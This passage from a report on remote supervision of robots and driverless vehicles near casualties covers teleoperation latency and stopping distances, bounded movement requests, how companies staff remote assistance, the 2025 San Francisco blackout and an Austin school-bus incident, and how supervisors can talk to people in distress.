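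Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, because the participants' slowdown and brain activity levelled off there. That would be a poor limit near a casualty, since accuracy had already fallen at a delay of 300 milliseconds and the levelling off may mean people had run out of ways to compensate. The test was also easy, with a constant delay and nobody in the robot's way. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a harmful drop in performance between two delays.

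These figures cover the whole loop, whereas companies often quote latency in one direction. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. If latency is the same in both directions, the round trips take about 300 and 500 milliseconds, at or beyond the point where Chen's participants got worse. This isn't a fault in Waymo's system, because its remote staff don't steer, but the same links would be marginal for steering.

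Delay is often longer for the video coming back than for the commands going out, because live video needs far more capacity. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes tests in which people drove with a steering wheel and pedals over a real wireless network. Commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle, and the return direction took 300, so a company that measured only the outgoing commands would have missed most of the delay. The researchers then raised the outgoing delay to as much as 500 milliseconds, for a total of 800.

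The vehicle adds its own delay after the command arrives. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) analyses about 250 seconds of remote driving and reports steering delays of up to 750 milliseconds, largely because of the car's steering system. The paper describes the system as safe below 20 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, which may be acceptable on an empty road but not beside a paramedic.

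The delay also has to be steady. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) note that it varies with location, network congestion and weather. An operator can learn to allow for a constant delay, but not for one that doubles without warning. Software can hold back the faster pictures so that all arrive equally late, but this makes the average delay longer. Ji and colleagues instead add an automatic "act-and-wait" controller to the human's steering to keep the vehicle stable, which resembles the habit Ferrell's operators developed on their own.

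### How far the car travels before it brakes

Suppose latency is 250 milliseconds each way, and an operator who is already watching takes one second to react. The brakes then come on 1.5 seconds after something goes wrong, by which time the car has travelled 1.3 metres at 2 mph or 6.7 metres at 10 mph. Braking at 3 metres per second squared adds about 13 centimetres at 2 mph and 3.3 metres at 10 mph.

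Someone lying beside a car may be half a metre from its wheels, with a paramedic kneeling in the gap. At 2 mph, the car would travel 1.3 metres before braking, which is enough to roll a wheel over an arm or a leg. At 10 mph, it would travel more than 6 metres before braking, farther than the Cruise car dragged the woman in San Francisco.

The same sum gives the most latency that a movement allows:

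*longest total latency = distance the robot may travel before braking ÷ speed − reaction time*

If the car may travel one metre at 2 mph, the link delays in both directions can total only 0.12 seconds, which few mobile links will achieve reliably. At 10 mph, the car would travel more than one metre even if the link had no delay.

The operator could drive more slowly instead. To keep the car within 20 centimetres despite a 1.5-second delay, the operator has to stay below about 13 centimetres per second, or 0.3 mph. It would be simpler to tell the car to move 20 centimetres and stop, because neither the link nor the operator's reaction would affect where it stops.

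Manual control is therefore mostly useful where nobody is close. If a car is blocking an ambulance and has 15 metres of clear road ahead, a remote driver could reasonably move it at 10 mph. The remote link is inadequate if a casualty is anywhere near the car's path.

### Seeing the scene and taking over

Black's operators found depth hard to judge on a television screen. They often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, believing it was lined up. They could move the arm back and forth until the position looked right only when there was no delay. A supervisor trying to judge the gap between a tyre and someone's hand has the same problem, and must not solve it by trial and error. A second camera pointed along the gap would help, as would a measured distance on the screen.

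The supervisor also needs to know how old the picture is, because a frozen image of an empty road looks just like a live one. The display should show the picture's age and go blank when that age passes a limit.

Black had switched off the arm's force feedback to the operator's hand, so people sometimes pressed the arm hard against the table without noticing and couldn't understand why it wouldn't move. A remote driver can't feel a wheel pushing against a body either. The robot should stop by itself when it meets unexpected resistance, even under manual control.

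The one-second reaction time in the example is for an operator who already understands the scene. Someone who has just received an alert needs much longer. The ten NASA drone pilots took an average of 34 seconds, even though they had an automated assistant and only had to choose a prepared command.

The robot should therefore stop or hold its position before anyone takes manual control. A slow takeover then delays help for the casualty but doesn't cause a collision. If the robot can't hold for long, perhaps because it is a drone with a minute of battery left, a supervisor who has just joined should leave the landing to its software.

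Learning to drive a vehicle remotely takes a good deal of practice. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainees in Las Vegas at Vay, a car-sharing company that drives its cars remotely and where Hans works. The trainees drove about 14,300 kilometres in real traffic with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers had to step in 183 times because of the trainees' driving, but only two of those cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car.

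Interventions were most frequent during a trainee's first 200 kilometres, or about 11 hours at trainees' average speed at that stage. Improvement levelled off after 400 to 500 kilometres. The skill a driver near a casualty needs most is braking to an exact point, but in a separate survey of 19 remote drivers, 11 named braking as a challenge because they couldn't feel the car slow down and found distance and speed hard to judge.

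Vay's drivers also had dry roads, daylight and good network coverage, and they had no takeover to manage because they were already driving. A supervisor who takes control twice a month to move a car 20 metres would need more than 400 years to drive 200 kilometres. So a company that offers manual control as a last resort has to provide the practice on a test track or in a simulator, with realistic delays.

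### Balance and a link that drops

Some robots fall over without active control. If a walking robot's weight is centred about a metre above the ground, a small lean grows roughly 110-fold in 1.5 seconds, so a lean of 0.1 degrees becomes 11 degrees before a remote operator's correction arrives. The robot therefore has to balance itself while the operator chooses only its direction and speed. The same applies to a hovering drone, whose software should keep it level and correct for wind.

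To prepare for a lost link, the designer can let the robot move only while fresh commands keep arriving. If a car brakes after half a second without a command, the delay and braking together carry it about 60 centimetres at 2 mph and more than 5 metres at 10 mph.

Stopping when the link drops is safe only if every point along the path is a safe place to stop. Suppose a wheel is resting against someone's leg and the only way out is over their foot. If the link drops halfway, the wheel stays on the foot. A remote supervisor shouldn't attempt that movement however good the link seems, since a rescuer at the car can lift the wheel or finish the movement by hand.

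### What the driverless car companies allow

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The table combines their letters with later answers in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? | One-way latency reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No, advice only | None given |
| May Mobility | No, they suggest or approve movements | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
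| Motional | No, they suggest or approve paths | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No, limited input only | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | Advice only, apart from an unused 2 mph nudge | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No, guidance only | Worst case 333 ms |

Security is one argument for leaving out remote driving. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Aurora's trucks are designed not to allow remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder can't drive them remotely either. The drawback is that someone has to travel to the vehicle when the software can't work out how to proceed.

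Waymo's nudge function is for moving a stopped car fully onto the shoulder of a high-speed road from the adjacent lane. A specially trained employee in the US can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph. The steering angle stays fixed, so the operator can't make a wrong steering correction. Waymo told Markey that staff had never used this function outside training.

The nudge as Waymo describes it would not have freed the car that blocked the ambulance in Austin, because that car was sideways across a city street.

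Tesla allows its staff to take direct control after every other option has failed. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to reach it. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control starts only when the car is stationary, which is the safer rule near people.

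Tesla also checks the connection quality and the car's state before it accepts commands, but doesn't give the latency at which it would refuse them. Its examples of safety limits don't include automatic braking for a person. With a 10 mph limit and the delays assumed earlier, the car could travel 6.7 metres before it starts braking. Tesla should set a much lower limit whenever the car has detected someone nearby or may have hit someone.

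Markey's office found that the companies' average latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It concluded that, with no federal standard, each company appeared to have set its own safety threshold. The evidence for this is indirect, because the companies reported how long their signals take, not the delay at which they would stop using the link. None of them published such a limit, so the public can't tell whether the thresholds are strict, loose or missing.

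The office also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That figure does not apply directly to companies that only give advice, because a suggestion to go round a parked lorry may still be good half a second later if the car checks the road before acting. However, the Waymo car that passed a school bus on bad advice is a reason to doubt that this check always works.

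### Requests that the robot can shorten or refuse

An operator can make a bounded request, a middle option between advising the robot and steering it. The robot checks the request before it moves. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version for drones. The team, mostly at the University of Notre Dame, designed it for an operator near the drone who uses speech, gestures or buttons on a screen.

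Each request goes through these steps:

1. **Interpret.** The software works out what the operator wants and how confident it is. It ignores unclear requests.
2. **Validate.** It predicts the drone's path and checks the distance to the ground, obstacles and other drones, as well as whether its own position and map data are reliable.
3. **Constrain.** If the full movement is unsafe, it tries shorter versions along the same path. If none is safe, it rejects the request.
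4. **Execute.** The drone makes the approved movement.
5. **Monitor.** The software keeps checking during the movement and makes the drone hold its position if a limit is about to fail.

A single request moves the drone at most one metre sideways, forwards or backwards, or half a metre up or down. The drone must also stay within a set distance, for example 5 metres, of a starting point called the anchor.

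If the operator says "go forward" and a slope leaves only 60 centimetres of safe space, the drone goes 60 centimetres. The drone measures the movement itself, so latency doesn't affect how far it goes. Something may still change during the delay between the picture and the request, so the drone checks again before it moves.

For their first tests, Nelson and colleagues built a prototype that accepted all three kinds of input and controlled a simple simulated drone. They added obstacles to the simulation, and the drone stopped or shortened its movements when it detected a violation. The gesture tests used close-range video in ideal conditions. The team postponed work on turns, and the model doesn't yet account for wind, errors in satellite positioning or communication delay. The tests are evidence that the logic works, but they don't provide a failure rate that a rescue service could use.

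The model would need several changes before anyone used it near a casualty. Its list of hazards covers terrain and other drones but has no separate rule for people on the ground, so its limits should include a standoff distance from the casualty. The anchor also moves with each new command, so ten one-metre requests can take the drone 10 metres towards someone even though each step is within bounds. The standoff distance therefore has to be measured from the person.

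Directions such as "right" can also be misinterpreted. The drone turns to face its operator and takes "right" to mean the operator's right, which is the drone's own left. This suits someone standing in front of the drone, but a remote supervisor looking through its camera would expect "right" to mean the drone's right, and could send it into the person they were trying to avoid. Saying "towards the road" or marking a point on the picture would be safer.

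Making only part of a requested movement can also be worse than refusing it. Suppose a supervisor tells a car to back up one metre to take a wheel off someone's sleeve, but the car detects only 40 centimetres of safe space. If it backs up 40 centimetres, the wheel may stop on the person's hand. Near a casualty, the robot should report how far it can go and wait for the supervisor to accept before it moves.

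### When a robot should refuse an order

Near a casualty, a robot should almost never refuse an order to stop or keep away. If following the order literally would cause harm, the robot should take the safe action closest to what was ordered and report it. For example, a drone told to "stop" above a swimmer should hover rather than switch off its motors.

Orders to move need a stricter check, even though it will often block safe ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 remote orders to move near a casualty would make the robot hit someone. A check that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones would refuse 140 orders, of which only 45 would have been dangerous. The check would still be worth having if hitting someone is more than about twice as bad as delaying a safe movement, which it nearly always is.

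The numbers are invented, but any cautious check will probably produce more false alarms than real ones. Supervisors would notice this, and if their screen had a "proceed anyway" button, they would soon press it out of habit. To override a refusal, they should have to add new information, such as confirmation from someone who has looked behind the wheel. The robot can help by giving its reason, for example "object 40 centimetres behind the left rear wheel", and showing the picture.

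In this example, the robot would still accept five of the 50 dangerous orders. Because a robot may accept an order to move when the way is not clear, the supervisor should keep watching and be ready to stop it.

Someone can also die if the software wrongly blocks a movement. If no rescuer is there to override it, the supervisor can request a different route or a shorter movement. The company should decide beforehand which emergencies justify relaxing a limit.

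### Links too slow for steering

Radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so an underwater robot without a cable usually communicates by sound. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, so each message takes a second to reach a robot 1.5 kilometres away. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 3 metres while its report reached the operator, the operator took a second to react, and the order to stop came back. Acoustic links usually carry too little data for live video, so the operator can't see a diver the robot is approaching.

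Manual control isn't feasible over a link too slow for live video and steering. The supervisor can instead send a bounded request, such as "rise 5 metres, and stop if anything comes within 2 metres". The robot should discard late orders to move, but a time limit of a few seconds could also reject good orders that had travelled a long way. It works better to have the robot move only if the diver is still where its last report placed them. A cable would allow live video and steering with hardly any delay, but it can snag on wreckage or on the diver.

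Surface ships have better links, and IMO's Code has a chapter on these links. Their capacity, reliability and latency should be good enough for safe operation, but the Code sets no maximum delay. Instead, the company has to set requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation, and monitor the link against them. When capacity falls, the most important data should go first, in an order the company has set beforehand.

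A company could treat an approach to someone in the water as a separate phase with its own limit. If a rescue craft is closing on a swimmer at 0.5 metres per second and may travel 2 metres before it starts to slow down, the latency formula allows a round-trip delay of 3 seconds, which a satellite link can meet. At 3 metres per second, the result is negative, as it was for the car at 10 mph.

The priorities also need to change for that phase, so that the stop command and the view of the swimmer come before engine data and routine reports. The Code requires the remote station to show the state of the connection, so the supervisor should be able to see when the connection no longer meets the limit. The craft should then stop accepting steering commands and hold clear of the swimmer. It should also stop its propeller if it can do so without drifting into them.

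## Keeping supervisors able to notice and act in time

Even with a perfect link, a supervisor can act too late because they have stopped following what the robot is doing or are busy with another one. The first problem is mostly psychological. The second depends mostly on whether there are enough supervisors for the robots that need attention, and events in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how quickly there can be too few.

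### Why people who only watch lose track

A driver has to keep track of the road to steer, but someone watching a car drive itself can lose track of it for minutes without consequence. If the automation then fails, the watcher has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. How much understanding they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively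 receiving it. If they are right, a louder alarm is only a partial remedy. It will rouse an inattentive supervisor, but even an alert supervisor who has only been watching will need time to understand the situation.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave thirty people a simulated control task and varied how the work was divided between person and computer. While everything worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, people recovered worse if they had been taken out of that part of the job. A company that chooses an arrangement by how well it runs on ordinary days may therefore choose one that does badly in an emergency.

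These are old laboratory experiments, and nobody in them was supervising a robot. The NASA drone simulation is closer to the job. Without an assistant, eight of the ten pilots never acted on the failing battery. Yet the pilots' ratings of their own awareness of the situation averaged 27.4 out of 46 without the assistant and 27.25 with it. Dulchinos and colleagues point out that the questionnaire may be too blunt to pick up a difference. Still, a company can't find out whether its supervisors have lost track of the situation by asking them, because supervisors who have missed a fault don't know they missed it.

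The pilots also rated their workload as low throughout, so overload probably doesn't explain why they missed the battery. With the assistant, nine of the ten followed its recommendations and the tenth acted before one arrived. The experimenters had scripted sensible recommendations, so the study didn't measure how many pilots would have caught a bad one.

### How many robots one person can supervise

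A rough upper limit comes from how long a robot can be left alone:

*robots per supervisor = (time a robot runs alone + time it needs help) ÷ time it needs help*

If each drone runs alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one supervisor can handle at most five drones. This limit assumes that the drones need attention at different times. If each one needs help at random for a fifth of the time, two or more of the five will need it together about 26% of the time. With three drones this falls to about 10%, and with two it is 4%.

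Experiments point to similarly small numbers when the work is demanding. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators with a lot of control work managed two drones well, but even experienced operators had trouble with three or more in complex settings. The NASA pilots had four drones, but these flew planned routes and needed almost nothing from the pilots until something broke.

Robots working in the same place often need help at the same moment for the same reason, which is harder to manage than requests that overlap by chance. This happened when the weather worsened around all four NASA drones. The pilots had a prepared command that could send every drone home at once. Without such a command, a supervisor has to solve the same problem four times, and the last drone has to wait for the other three.

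A supervisor should oversee only one robot when that robot is close to a casualty. When a drone finds someone in the water, its supervisor should pass the other drones to a colleague, or order them to hold if no colleague is free.

Driverless taxi companies work on a different scale because their remote staff don't monitor the cars continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty to answer questions for its 3,000 cars. Agents who aren't following a car can't lose track of it, but they have to understand each scene from scratch.

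One agent for every 43 cars is workable if the cars seldom need help. If each request takes three minutes, 70 agents can handle 1,400 an hour, or one from each car about every two hours. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars send requests, and Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose this.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

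Suppose those 70 agents receive 200 requests every ten minutes on an ordinary day, and each request takes three minutes to handle. The requests need 600 agent-minutes of work, and the agents have 700 available. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait is a few seconds.

If a citywide incident raises the number of requests to 300 every ten minutes, handling them takes 900 agent-minutes, but 70 agents can provide only 700. After an hour, the backlog is 1,200 agent-minutes, or 400 requests. The agents need about 17 minutes to work through that, so a new request will wait about 17 minutes.

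| Requests every ten minutes | Agent-minutes needed (700 available) | Wait for a new request after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | A few seconds |
| 250 | 750 | 4 minutes |
| 300 | 900 | 17 minutes |
| 400 | 1,200 | 43 minutes |

These figures are invented, apart from the number of agents, but any queue behaves this way once demand exceeds capacity. A manager looking at a daily average would see almost no sign of the overload. In this example, one such hour raises the agents' average workload for the day from about 86% of their time to just under 88%.

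The backlog also remains after requests fall. If they drop back to 200 after the hour, the agents have only 100 spare agent-minutes in every ten minutes, so they need two more hours to catch up. On a real street it could take longer, because a car waiting for an answer blocks other cars, which may then ask for help too.

The company can add agents, cut the number of requests or answer each one faster. Answering in two minutes instead of three would bring the 300 requests back within capacity. Tired agents will speed up without being told to, but faster answers are risky when the question is whether to drive past children.

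### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

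The timeline draws on a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, and on the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first signals fail. By Waymo's account, its cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
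| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote agents rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask the company to move that car. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sends driverless car companies a message to avoid the area, and repeats it five minutes later. |
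| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue, and is still on hold at 5:53. |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again to ask when someone will come for the car in the ambulance's way. |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of stuck driverless cars reach their peak. |

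The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A city bus or tram lost 41 minutes behind another stalled Waymo.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo says that over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had ordinary causes such as congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. Much of the trouble therefore came from waiting for permission, and less of it from the cars' driving.

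A stopped car that starts moving again on its own can still do harm if an ambulance is behind it. The city can't work out how often this happened because Waymo keeps the location and length of each stop confidential.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city's emergency operators were also busier than usual that day, receiving about 40% more calls.

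Over five hours, 2 hours and 36 minutes is about half of one person's time. Two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of those calls immediately. But according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline, so requests about traffic lights were in effect holding up dispatchers' calls.

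Faster answers would not have been enough for the ambulance. At 5:28, staff asked Waymo to move the car, and 27 minutes later they were still trying to find out when a field team would arrive.

The city had a similar but smaller incident six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, during another activation of its emergency centre. Dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response. SFMTA says that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Relying on the mayor is a poor backup for a hotline, since the mayor can handle only one incident at a time and may not be available.

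### What Waymo changed

Waymo's most useful change reduces the number of requests cars send to staff. The company's product director told the hearing that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to send requests about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Like the NASA pilots' command to send every drone home, this deals with a shared cause once instead of car by car. A new internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On the day of the blackout, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service.

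Both changes are specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, the cars may send requests about rubble, smoke or crowds in the road, and marking a blackout won't resolve those. For emergencies in general, Waymo has incident managers on duty at all hours. It told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking operational problems.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. The company also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED afterwards that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day work but not for a disaster. The queue example shows how the same 70 people can be enough for day-to-day work but too few for a disaster.

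Waymo told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its current rulemaking. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operators. Cummings has the better case, because California's rule that staff must answer rescuers within 30 seconds applies only to phone calls. A car can still block a street while waiting 17 minutes for a response from remote staff, without anyone breaking that rule.

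### A quick answer that was wrong

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus on its own side of the road.

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, then an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt.

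The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". It was daylight and the weather was clear. Perhaps the passing cars made it look as though the bus had finished loading. The account gives no response time, but only one car went by between the question and the answer, so the agent probably replied fairly quickly. A slow reply would have been safer, because the car had already stopped in the right place and would have stayed there.

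Part of the problem is that the question is worded as if "yes" and "no" were equally harmless, although a wrong "yes" makes the car wait briefly and a wrong "no" sends it past children. As with other orders to move, an answer that releases the car should need more support than one that keeps it still. The company could ask a second agent to confirm it, or have the car wait until its own cameras show the stop arms folded. The second agent should see a different camera view, because two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 10,000.

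According to Senator Markey's office, all seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this one followed it.

The cars have also made this mistake often enough for Waymo to issue a recall. The company said it had finished updating the software by November 2025, but most of the known violations happened after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. The agent in Michigan was therefore checking software with a known weakness, and that kind of check has to be more reliable than a quick glance.

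Even a low error rate adds up. If the 70 agents in the queue example together answer 1,400 requests an hour and get one in 1,000 wrong, they give a wrong answer about every 43 minutes.

### Ranking alerts by danger to people

Most of the 400 requests in that imaginary backlog can wait. With 70 agents working on three-minute requests, one becomes free every 2.6 seconds on average. An urgent alert that goes straight to the front therefore waits about three seconds, even when the ordinary wait is 17 minutes. Putting ten urgent alerts first delays everyone else by less than half a minute.

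The following order is a reasonable starting point.

| Rank | Situation | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot may have touched or trapped someone, or is the only help near a person in distress | A specialist, at once |
| 2 | The robot is blocking a rescuer or is inside an emergency scene | A specialist who can talk to the rescuer |
| 3 | The robot is stopped where it could soon cause danger | The next free supervisor |
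| 4 | The robot has a routine question and is waiting somewhere safe | Anyone, in turn |

Urgent alerts are hard to tell from routine ones. A car at an unlit traffic light with an ambulance behind it may send the same request as a car on an empty street. The software can use other evidence, such as a siren or firefighters working at a nearby address. If a rescuer calls about a car, its request should go to the top of the queue, whatever the car's software has concluded. Requests should also move up the longer they wait, because a harmless stop can become an obstruction when the traffic changes.

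Ranking helps only if there are few alerts at the top. In a preliminary experiment, Barr and colleagues put drone alerts and messages from an advisory program in separate tabs. Operators felt pressured to answer the drones and often missed important messages from the adviser, so the team put everything into one list with two colours. Their operators can also raise the confidence threshold a drone must meet before it reports a possible victim. Raising it reduces false alerts but misses more people, and an overloaded operator will be tempted to set the threshold too high.

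Under the alerts chapter of the IMO Code for autonomous ships, one situation should produce only one alert where practicable, and the system should be able to keep high-priority alerts to a minimum. Each alert should tell the operator enough to understand the consequences and choose a response. Other stations may see an alert, but only the station in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence it. A station that handles several ships should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass some ships to another station.

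IMO also wants abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship to count as alarms. This rule would have suited San Francisco. Fifty cars sending queries about dark signals within a few minutes are evidence of one large event, and a manager should hear about it as one event while there is still time to act. But the grouping must not hide exceptions, such as a car with an ambulance behind it, which needs its own alert.

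### Specialists and reserve staff

Some alerts occupy a supervisor for a long time, and the supervisor can't handle them properly while also answering other questions, such as those about roadworks. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came.

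Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, whose members are certified to coordinate with emergency responders and manage what happens after a collision. The 70 agents on duty include members of this team, but the company doesn't say how many.

A specialist team has to stay out of the ordinary queue, even when that queue is long and the specialists are idle. If a manager uses them to shorten the wait, they will be busy with routine questions when a citywide emergency begins. Trained supervisors from the general pool should also be ready to take incidents when every specialist is busy. If a team has four specialists and each spends 20 minutes on an incident, a fifth incident may otherwise have to wait most of that time.

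Reserve staff deal with the general surge. In the queue example, 20 extra agents would only stop the backlog from growing. If 40 extra agents start work half an hour into the surge, the longest wait is about seven minutes and the backlog is gone half an hour later. To call them in time, the company needs a fixed trigger, such as more requests than its staff can handle, because a manager who waits to be sure will act too late. The reserve staff should also work somewhere the emergency won't reach. During the blackout, Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

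If no reserve is available, the company can reduce the number of robots. For example, it could stop sending cars into an area when the expected wait there passes two minutes, and park those already inside while traffic is still moving. Waymo did something similar at 5:55 pm, after the streets had filled up.

Waymo's fleet is also growing, and in October 2026 Claims Journal carried reports that the company plans to expand to 20,000 cars. At February's ratio, it would need about 470 agents on duty. A larger pool of agents handles random variation better, but an earthquake would also stop more cars at once, so the reserve has to grow with the number of cars in any one city.

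### Watches that keep people attentive

IMO doesn't set a maximum number of ships per operator. The crewing chapter of its Code says staffing should be sufficient to respond effectively to emergencies and should take fatigue into account. Operators need enough time before a watch to understand the situation they are taking over. The Code also says watch duties should be "designed to maintain operational attentiveness". This is a sound answer to the problem Endsley and Kiris described, but the Code leaves the design to the company.

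One way to keep supervisors attentive is to give them real decisions at intervals, such as choosing which part of a river a drone searches next. They can also say what they expect the robot to do before it acts, so that they notice when their understanding is out of date. A button they must press every ten minutes is much less useful, since it shows only that someone is awake. It would be better to ask them now and then which drone has the least battery left and check the answer. Unlike the NASA pilots' ratings of themselves, this would reveal a supervisor who has lost track without knowing it.

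Watches also have to be short enough for supervisors to stay alert. According to the California State Assembly, remote drivers of heavy driverless vehicles in the state may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but remote drivers of other driverless vehicles have no such limit. Taxi drivers there must take a six-hour break after 12 hours at the wheel. These limits are for people who are driving. Someone who is only watching will probably lose track much sooner, so a company that wants them to notice a swimmer's raised arm late in the shift should move them to other work every hour or so.

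## Speaking with and helping a person in distress through the robot

A supervisor who sees a swimmer raise an arm can usually speak to them long before a lifeboat arrives, without bringing the robot any closer. Speaking carries risks, because a frightened person with nobody else to listen to will probably do what the supervisor says. If the supervisor promises a lifeboat in five minutes or calls the swimmer towards the boat, the swimmer may act on it before anyone can correct the mistake.

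### What to say, in order

These six steps are a starting point for talking to a conscious person. The examples are for a supervisor speaking to a swimmer through an uncrewed rescue craft.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Announce who is speaking and that a person is supervising the robot | "I'm Ana, from the coastguard. I can see you through this boat's camera." |
| 2. Ask a question the person can answer by voice or gesture | "Can you hear me? Shout or nod." |
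| 3. Say what the robot will do before it moves | "The boat will come closer, then stop." |
| 4. Give one instruction at a time | "Hold the rope." |
| 5. State truthfully when help will come | "The lifeboat will take 12 to 20 minutes." |
| 6. Keep contact until rescuers take over | "The lifeboat crew is beside you. Listen to them now." |

The announcement matters because people can be unsure whom they are talking to. Henkel, Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Field Exercise With a Social Telepresence Robot*, observed two search and rescue exercises in which medics spoke through a robot to volunteers playing trapped victims. The volunteers sometimes treated the robot as a channel to the medic and sometimes as a separate character, switching easily between the two. The researchers thought that treating the robot as a character might draw attention away from the medic. A supervisor should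 therefore give their own name, and any automatic message should begin by saying that it is automatic.

A person's reply to a simple question can show that they hear, understand and can move. The supervisor should ask for a gesture the person can make safely. A tired swimmer who lifts an arm out of the water sinks a little, so a nod is better. Someone under rubble may only be able to tap. People in trouble often wave without being asked, so a wave may not be a reply, and the supervisor should check with a second request, such as "now nod twice".

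A statement about the robot's next movement is a promise, so the supervisor has to make sure it is true before making it. Saying "The car will not move" is dangerous if the software can still make the car pull over, as happened with the Cruise car in San Francisco. The supervisor should lock the hold before giving that assurance.

Instructions should say what to do rather than what to avoid. If the link cuts off the start of "don't swim", the swimmer hears "swim". "Stay where you are" is safer because no part of it means the opposite.

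False reassurance is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the supervisor wants to be kind. If the lifeboat usually takes 12 minutes but sometimes takes 20, a swimmer who is told only "12 minutes" may decide after the twelfth minute that nobody is coming and try to reach the shore. When the estimate changes, the supervisor should say so before the old time runs out. If no boat has set out, the honest thing to say is "I'm calling the lifeboat now". The supervisor should also avoid saying "You're going to be fine", because nobody can make that medical prediction from video.

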